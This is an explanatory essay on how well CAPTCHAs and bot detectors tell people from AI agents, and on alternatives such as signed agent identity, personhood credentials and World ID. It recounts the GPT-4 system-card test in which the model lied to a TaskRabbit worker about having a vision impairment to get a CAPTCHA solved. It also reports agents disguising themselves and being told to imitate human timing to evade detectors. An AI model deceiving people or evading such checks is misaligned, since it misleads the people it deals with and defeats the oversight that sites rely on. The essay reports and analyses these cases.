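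Reading times give a more demanding test. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues used an experiment in which people read a sentence one word at a time, choosing at each step between a word that fits and one that doesn't. They gave an AI agent a link to the experiment and asked for human-like reaction times and about 95 per cent accuracy. The agent's averages looked very much like people's, but it exaggerated the way people slow down at the ends of sentences. It also failed to slow down at a point in some complicated sentences where an earlier theory had predicted that people would.

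Their first detector was trained only on human data and flagged whatever looked unusual. It caught every run by the agent, but only 35 per cent of the runs it flagged were the agent's. Adding a classifier trained on both human and agent data removed all the errors. When the researchers told the agent to imitate people on every measure the detector used, it still caught 90 per cent of the agent's runs and flagged no people. At those rates, a person's run is about 10 times as likely as the agent's to go unflagged. Instructing the agent to imitate people weakened detection less than training did in the CogCAPTCHA30 experiments, though the tasks and the agents were different.

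The first detector's false alarms are relevant to a dispute among psychologists. In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues suggested in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, based on patterns in response times, that bots might already have got into one of their Prolific datasets. Andrey Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times don't imply bots. Members of the original group accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but still think agents threaten online behavioral experiments.

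### Invisible scoring

Most visitors never see the test that uses their traces, because the scoring runs in the background. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) checked the front pages of 350,174 popular websites and found one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 of them. About two-thirds of those sites (24,073) used Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which sets no puzzle. The true numbers must be higher, because many sites protect only their sign-up or payment pages.

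Ousat and colleagues found that a score of this kind can depend more on a visitor's account and browser history than on whether the visitor acts like a person. A high score may therefore mean little more than that the browser looks familiar.

Proof of Human, a company that sells such a system, published the most recent comparison in October 2026. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents in 2026* covers five systems. Turnstile, Cloudflare's puzzle-free check, caught none of the runs by three AI agents. reCAPTCHA v3 caught between 72 and 100 per cent of each agent's runs, but none of the runs by one disguised script. The samples were small, so the difference between 72 and 100 per cent may be partly due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why Turnstile missed every run by all three agents.

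The script had no AI model and could only follow steps that its author had written, yet it got past a system that caught most of the agents. Invisible scoring measures how closely a visitor resembles the automated traffic the system can recognize, so a more capable visitor isn't necessarily harder to catch.

Roundtable's previous comparison, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, had rather different results. It tested five systems on 150 sessions each, divided equally among simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents. The systems caught between 33 and 87 per cent of the sessions. Roundtable's own product came first, and systems that used both behaviour and device data did better than those that relied mainly on device data. Roundtable also shows an example from that time in which ChatGPT Agent got past reCAPTCHA v3.

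Roundtable acknowledges the weaknesses of that earlier test. It didn't measure how often the systems flagged people, and it ran the bots with their ordinary settings, without much effort to avoid detection. It also counted hCaptcha as successful whenever an agent didn't complete a puzzle it was shown. Many of the agents refused to try, although most could have solved the puzzles easily, so hCaptcha's figure is the highest it could plausibly be.

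Another seller, Resemble AI, reported an even better result for its own product, RAD-S1. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company tried six existing tools on disguised agents and that RAD-S1 caught at least 98.8 per cent of the same agents. Resemble AI gave neither the number of agents nor the error rate for people. Without that error rate, the 98.8 per cent can't show how strongly a flag suggests a machine, because a tool that flagged every visitor would catch 100 per cent. If RAD-S1 wrongly flagged half of all people, it would be only about twice as likely to flag an agent as a person.

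Prolific tested its detector on surveys completed by people as well as by AI chatbots. According to Retraction Watch, it flagged all 125 of the chatbots' surveys and none of the 124 completed by people. That result is compatible with a true rate of wrongly flagging people of up to about 3 per cent, which would still make a flag strong evidence that a chatbot completed the survey. But the result applies only to chatbots like those in Prolific's test.

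### What an undetected visitor shows

When a detector raises no alarm, how strongly that favours a person depends on what share of the machines visiting the site lack the signs it looks for. Suppose reCAPTCHA v3 wrongly flags 1 per cent of people, which is close to the 15 in about 1,800 whom Google's check rated as bots in the American political survey. A good score would then favour a person over the agent that it caught in 72 per cent of runs by about 3.5 to 1, but it would not help to tell a person from the disguised script. If half of the machines at a site were like that agent and half like that script, a good score would favour a person by about 1.5 to 1.

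Checking how a task is done is still useful to a site that wants fewer bots. The site can block software that shows known signs of automation without troubling most visitors, and a correct answer together with human-looking behavior is better evidence of a human than the answer alone. But a detector that misses a disguised bot today will probably miss it tomorrow, so ten clean visits from one account may be no better evidence than one.

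Even if the judgment that a person moved the mouse is correct, that person might be working for a solving service, and a program might do everything after the check. But an assistant that fills in forms for a disabled user may leave a machine's trace while doing exactly what that user wants. Password managers also fill in fields without any typing, and many people paste their addresses.

Undetected machines also distort a site's estimate of what share of its visitors are machines. Fortune points out that bot-detection systems can count only the automated traffic that identifies itself or matches a known signature, so an estimate based on the site's own detector leaves out the rest.

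## Who is being tested when people and machines work together?

A challenge tests whoever solves it, which may not be the person or program that later uses the account or writes the messages. A program can pay a person to solve its CAPTCHAs. A person can paste a question into a chatbot, and an agent can fill in a form because its user asked it to. In each case, the test can identify the solver correctly and still mislead the tester about who or what they are dealing with.

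### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

Established businesses such as 2Captcha relay puzzles to people who are paid to solve them. Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* lists these CAPTCHA farms among the earliest ways around the puzzles. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts the price at fractions of a cent per puzzle. At half a cent each, the CAPTCHAs for 1,000 free email accounts would cost $5.

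Even a puzzle that AI models rarely solve is a weaker test if programs can relay it to hired workers. People passed the 27 new puzzle types from Liu and colleagues about 17 times as often as the best agent. If one program in five sent those puzzles to workers who passed as often as other people, and the rest did as well as the best agent, programs overall would pass 24 per cent of the time. People would then pass only about 4 times as often as programs. Making the puzzles easier for people wouldn't help, because they would be easier for the hired workers too.

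### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the best-known relay. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the CAPTCHA answer.

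The model had a good deal of help from the researchers, as shown in a transcript later published by the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which ran the test and is now called METR. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the model began with a prompt that contained the plan. The prompt said that the model couldn't process images, that it should use 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to open a 2Captcha account. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.

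The team hadn't yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher followed the model's instructions for typing and clicking, and described the page to it in text. The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account and reported that it was ready.

When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that proposal with a line saying that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could. The model went back to the worker with a screenshot only after this edit. The worker identified the correct squares, the site showed a second puzzle, and the worker then asked whether the model was a robot.

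The model seems to have come up with the lie itself. The published transcript has no instruction to lie at that point, although the false name in the prompt was a hint. The worker solved the second puzzle too, and the model left five stars and a 10 per cent tip. By then the CAPTCHA had timed out, probably because relaying it through a person was slow, and the researcher ended the run. So the model never logged in, which OpenAI's account leaves out. OpenAI does report that the early versions of GPT-4 in these tests were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without help.

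The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person to get past a check, though only weak evidence that it could have organised the relay unaided. Opening a 2Captcha account also required solving a CAPTCHA, and a person solved it. The test correctly passed a human but did not stop the account from going to a machine.

### What does the tester need to know?

When a person and an AI work together, the question "Human or AI?" has no single answer. The tester usually wants to know something more specific, such as who produced the words (authorship), whether the person an agent acts for allowed this action (authorisation) or who answers for any harm (accountability). A website that gives things away may only want to limit each person to one account.

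| Case | Who passes or fails the challenge | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A spammer's program pays a solver | The solver | How many accounts one person controls |
| A survey respondent pastes the questions into a chatbot | The respondent | Who wrote the answers |
| An agent books a flight for its user | The agent | Whether the user allowed the purchase, and who pays if it goes wrong |
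| A patient phones a bank with an AI-generated voice | Both | Whether the caller is the account holder |

In the survey case, a CAPTCHA on the first page correctly confirms that the respondent is human, but it can't detect whether they then open a chatbot to answer the questions. Proof of identity wouldn't help either. The researcher has to examine the answers or how the respondent typed them, or run the survey in person.

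The phone call is based on a hypothetical case from Adler and colleagues, in which a man who has lost fluent speech after an illness talks through a tool that reproduces his own voice. Companies that block AI voices to stop scammers would also block him, and their detectors would be correct that the voice was artificial.

An agent may have its user's permission to use a website but not the website's. For example, Amazon sent cease-and-desist letters to Perplexity over its Comet browser, according to hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs. hCaptcha accuses Comet of disguising itself to avoid detection and argues that legitimate agents should identify themselves.

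Kevin Gosschalk, whose company Arkose Labs sells verification systems, told Communications of the ACM that sites should look for bad behaviour instead of trying to work out whether traffic is human. That suits a site troubled by spam, which is harmful whoever sends it, but not a survey or a dating site, where an undisclosed machine does harm even if it behaves well.

### Signed agents and signed permission

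If behaviour doesn't settle the matter, the tester can ask for some other kind of evidence. Each kind proves something fairly narrow.

| Method | What a valid result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identity | The request came from someone or something with a particular agent's key | Whether an AI, a script or a person composed it, and whether a user allowed it |
| Device attestation | The request came from a genuine device with approved software | Who or what operates the device, and how many devices one person owns |
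| Personhood credential | An issuer accepted the original holder as a person and had not given them one before | Who is using it now |
| World ID | Someone with irises new to the system visited a scanner | Who is using it now, unless the service also checks the user's face |
| Meeting in person | A person is present | Whether that person wrote the earlier messages |
| Known channel | The respondent controls that phone or account | Whether the respondent has help, or has stolen it |

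Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol for verifying an agent's identity with signatures. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A program that merely copies the agent's name will fail the check.

A signature tells a site which agent or operator sent a request. But Xu and colleagues point out that a person, a script and an agent can all hold the same valid credential, so a website can't use it to tell them apart. They designed their reverse CAPTCHA to fill this gap. A program that poses as a person also has no reason to sign its requests, so a missing signature isn't evidence that the visitor is human. Google's scheme for agents in reCAPTCHA has a similar limit, because it classes visitors as agents by what they declare about themselves and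 then scores their intentions.

A signature doesn't show that a user approved what the agent is doing. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives it a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

Payment systems apply the same idea to single purchases. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate that includes a hash of the transaction. An agent with a mandate for a $200 flight can't use it for a $2,000 one, because the hash won't match. It might still present the same mandate twice, so other researchers have proposed making each mandate valid only once. *Provable Authority* proposes checking the agent's limits at each payment and setting the money aside first, so that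 two simultaneous purchases can't both spend the last of an allowance.

A credential is not much use to a bank that can't look up who stands behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that agents need a public registry for tracing ownership, and that none exists yet. It suggests copying the certificate system browsers use to verify websites, and estimates that each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, and it will probably be harder to persuade operators to register and to decide who keeps the registry.

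### Devices and personhood credentials

In device attestation, a chip in a phone or laptop signs a statement that the device is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. This stops a program on a rented server from pretending to be a phone, but it doesn't stop an agent from operating a real one. Someone with fifty phones can also pass fifty times. Adler and colleagues likewise argue that hardware security keys and phone numbers aren't scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

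A fingerprint reader on the device adds less assurance than it seems to. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell, warned in Communications of the ACM that a server receiving a scan from a remote user can't verify that the scan is legitimate or that anyone supervised it.

Personhood credentials are designed to enforce scarcity directly. Adler and colleagues base them on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or to break modern cryptography. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a person who hasn't already received a credential from it. It might use an existing identity document, a biometric scan or the word of existing members. The holder can then show a website that she has a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website doesn't learn her name or which credential she used. She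 has a different pseudonym on each site, so the sites and the issuer can't combine their records of the credential's use.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each limited to one credential per person. If a site accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can open at most 15 accounts. If the site relied on CAPTCHAs instead, the same person could open 1,000 accounts by paying a solving service $5.

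Tobin South, one of the paper's authors, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the credentials let you "prove you are human without revealing anything else about your identity". They prove only that a person enrolled, not that a person is typing now. The paper predicts "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI, if sites don't limit how often a credential can be used. Even with a limit, a man could hand his one verified dating profile to an agent to run a romance scam. A dating site that wanted to forbid this would have to go back to judging behaviour, for example by looking for users who are online at all hours.

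The paper responds that one fake profile does much less damage than a thousand, and that a site can ban the credential behind it. Credentials should also expire, or holders should have to prove from time to time that they still have them.

That depends on what it costs to rent a credential. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (*Who Watches the Watchmen?*, 2020) argue that belonging to a credential system must be worth more to people than selling their membership. Solving one CAPTCHA takes a worker a few seconds, so the price is tiny. Someone who lends out a credential risks being shut out of the sites that ban it, and would presumably want much more than half a cent.

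Juels, who worked on a similar system called CanDID, says it makes users more accountable but doesn't ensure that a person rather than an AI is behind a user's activities.

A person could also use a credential to vouch for an agent. A marketplace might accept only agents linked to a credential, and suspend the credential if the agent cheats. This gives limited accountability because, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, someone who wants to sue over an agent's actions has to know whose agent it was, and the credential hides that.

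### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, bases its credential on the eyes. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a visitor's face and irises to confirm that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before. World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, making it the largest system of its kind that Adler and colleagues knew of, though they did not assess whether it meets their requirements. By October 2026 people in more than 150 countries could download the app, but proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

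World has tried to narrow the gap between enrolling and being present with a product for Zoom, which became generally available on 18 October 2026. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the product compares the Orb's photograph of a person's face, a live selfie taken in the app, and frames from the video call. If they match, a "Human" badge appears beside the participant. This is better evidence than a credential alone because it connects the enrolled person to a face on the screen.

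However, one check keeps the badge on that Zoom account for 24 hours, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Unless something else rechecks the video, a fraudster who took over the account the next morning could appear with the badge. The badge also can't show whether the person on the screen is reading out a chatbot's answers. World is offering banks related tools, including verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). No bank had publicly signed up when the tools launched.

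### Meeting in person or on a known channel

To advertise its Zoom badge, World cites the case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. She might have prevented the loss more simply by ending the call and phoning a colleague on a number she already had. That is much safer than trusting an incoming call, because the fraudster would have to control the colleague's phone as well as imitate the voice.

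Calling a trusted number only works between people who already have some connection. Someone who has met a stranger online has no such number, so she may have to meet him in person. The meeting would show that he exists, but not that he wrote the messages that led to it. Xu and colleagues mention RentAHuman.ai, where agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent could hire someone to attend the meeting. She can at least ask him about things they discussed and see whether he checks his phone before answering.

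Some online communities use meetings to limit people to one identity each. Siddarth and colleagues describe the general principle as finding something that is easy for a person to do once but hard to do twice. Simultaneous meetings fit this well because nobody can attend two of them, but they require everyone to turn up.

### Privacy and exclusion

The most obvious objection to credentials is that some people won't be able to get one. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. They reply that issuers don't have to rely on such documents, and that sites can keep credentials optional and offer extra features to people who have them.

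But optional credentials may not stay optional. Adler and colleagues themselves use an argument from economics that honest users will volunteer proof, so anyone who doesn't will look suspicious. How suspicious they should look depends on how many people have a credential. If 95 per cent of a site's human visitors have one and none of its bots do, a bot is 20 times as likely as a person to arrive without one. If only 40 per cent of people have one, the ratio is 1.7 to 1, and a site that treated everyone else as a bot would turn away most of its human visitors. Even at 95 per cent, such a site would turn away the remaining 5 per cent, many of whom would be refugees or others who already struggle to prove who they are.

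Credentials could also help governments silence people. A hostile government might refuse to issue them to dissidents, whose posts would then carry less weight. Having several issuers helps, but not if the only alternative to the government's credential needs special hardware that the government can keep out of the country.

Mauro Migliardi of Padua University told Communications of the ACM that using one credential across many sites could build up a behavioural fingerprint that leads back to a person. Separate pseudonyms are meant to prevent this. They stop sites from matching the credential itself but not from recognising someone's browser, as Adler and colleagues admit.

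Regulators have objected to World in particular. In May 2024, according to Torpey, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to end its scans there, calling the photographs it took of faces and irises "unnecessary and excessive". Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data in May 2025, and the Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order that October. The Kenyan and Philippine objections concerned consent, because World had offered people its cryptocurrency for enrolling. World points out that its code is open and that users keep the signed Orb image on their own phones. That is a reasonable answer to worries about a central store of photographs, but it doesn't address whether someone who needs the money can freely agree to a scan.

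There is also a conflict of interest. Sam Altman co-founded both World's parent company and OpenAI, whose products make it easier to pass for a person online. *Personhood credentials* lists OpenAI as the affiliation of two of its three corresponding authors, although it says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

### CAPTCHAs as a cost on abuse

There is a defence of CAPTCHAs that doesn't require them to identify anyone. Adler and colleagues note that many sites use them to make abuse unprofitable, and may count them as a success even if some bots get through. Let c be what an attacker spends on each attempt apart from the CAPTCHA, s the cost of having the CAPTCHA solved, and p the share of attempts that pass. Each account then costs the attacker

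(c + s) / p

and the attack is worthwhile only if an account brings in more than that. With c at a tenth of a cent, s at half a cent and p at 90 per cent, an account costs two-thirds of a cent. A spammer who makes half a cent from each account will give up, while one who makes two cents will carry on.

The price of human solvers limits how much a CAPTCHA can deter attackers. In 2025 the agent o3 cost roughly $8 for each puzzle it passed, about 1,600 times as much as a half-cent worker, so a sensible attacker would have hired the worker. Making a puzzle harder for AI doesn't raise the worker's price unless the puzzle also takes people longer, and then honest visitors have to spend longer on it too. At $15 an hour, the 32 seconds that Cloudflare estimated for an average CAPTCHA are worth about 13 cents of a visitor's time, already more than the half cent an attacker pays a worker. If AI models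 become cheaper than the workers, attackers will pay even less.

CAPTCHA companies say their tests still work. In a February 2026 post on its own site, *hCaptcha CAPTCHAs: Highly Effective Against Bots and Agents in 2026*, hCaptcha claims that it regularly sees attack traffic fall by 70 to 90 per cent after a site installs its Enterprise product, even if the site already had other defences. It says attackers now spread their requests over millions of home internet connections, each making only one or a few a day, so filters that look for busy addresses miss them. A puzzle adds work to every request, wherever it comes from. The company also replaces puzzles once bots start to solve them.

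This is a seller's figure about its own customers, and it compares traffic before and after without a control group. Sites tend to buy protection when an attack is at its worst, so some of the drop would have happened anyway. Less traffic also may not mean less harm. For example, a site that faces 1,000 attempts a day, of which 1 per cent succeed, gets ten bad accounts a day. If a CAPTCHA drives away 900 of those attempts, but the remaining 100 come from skilled attackers who succeed 10 per cent of the time, the site still gets ten.

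Ullrich (2026), a site operator with no CAPTCHA to sell, reports in *Why we use CAPTCHAs* that he put Cloudflare's Turnstile on some pages of a security site because bots were slowing it down. Only about one request in 300 passed, and he concludes that 99.7 per cent came from bots. This assumes that every request that didn't pass came from a bot, although he found at least one kind of false positive on the login page. The share of bots is therefore uncertain, but turning away nearly all requests presumably reduced the load on the server.

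A site's operators could test whether its CAPTCHA is worth keeping by switching it off for a random tenth of visitors and comparing the share of accounts in each group that later turn out to be abusive. They should also compare the share of people in each group who abandon sign-up.
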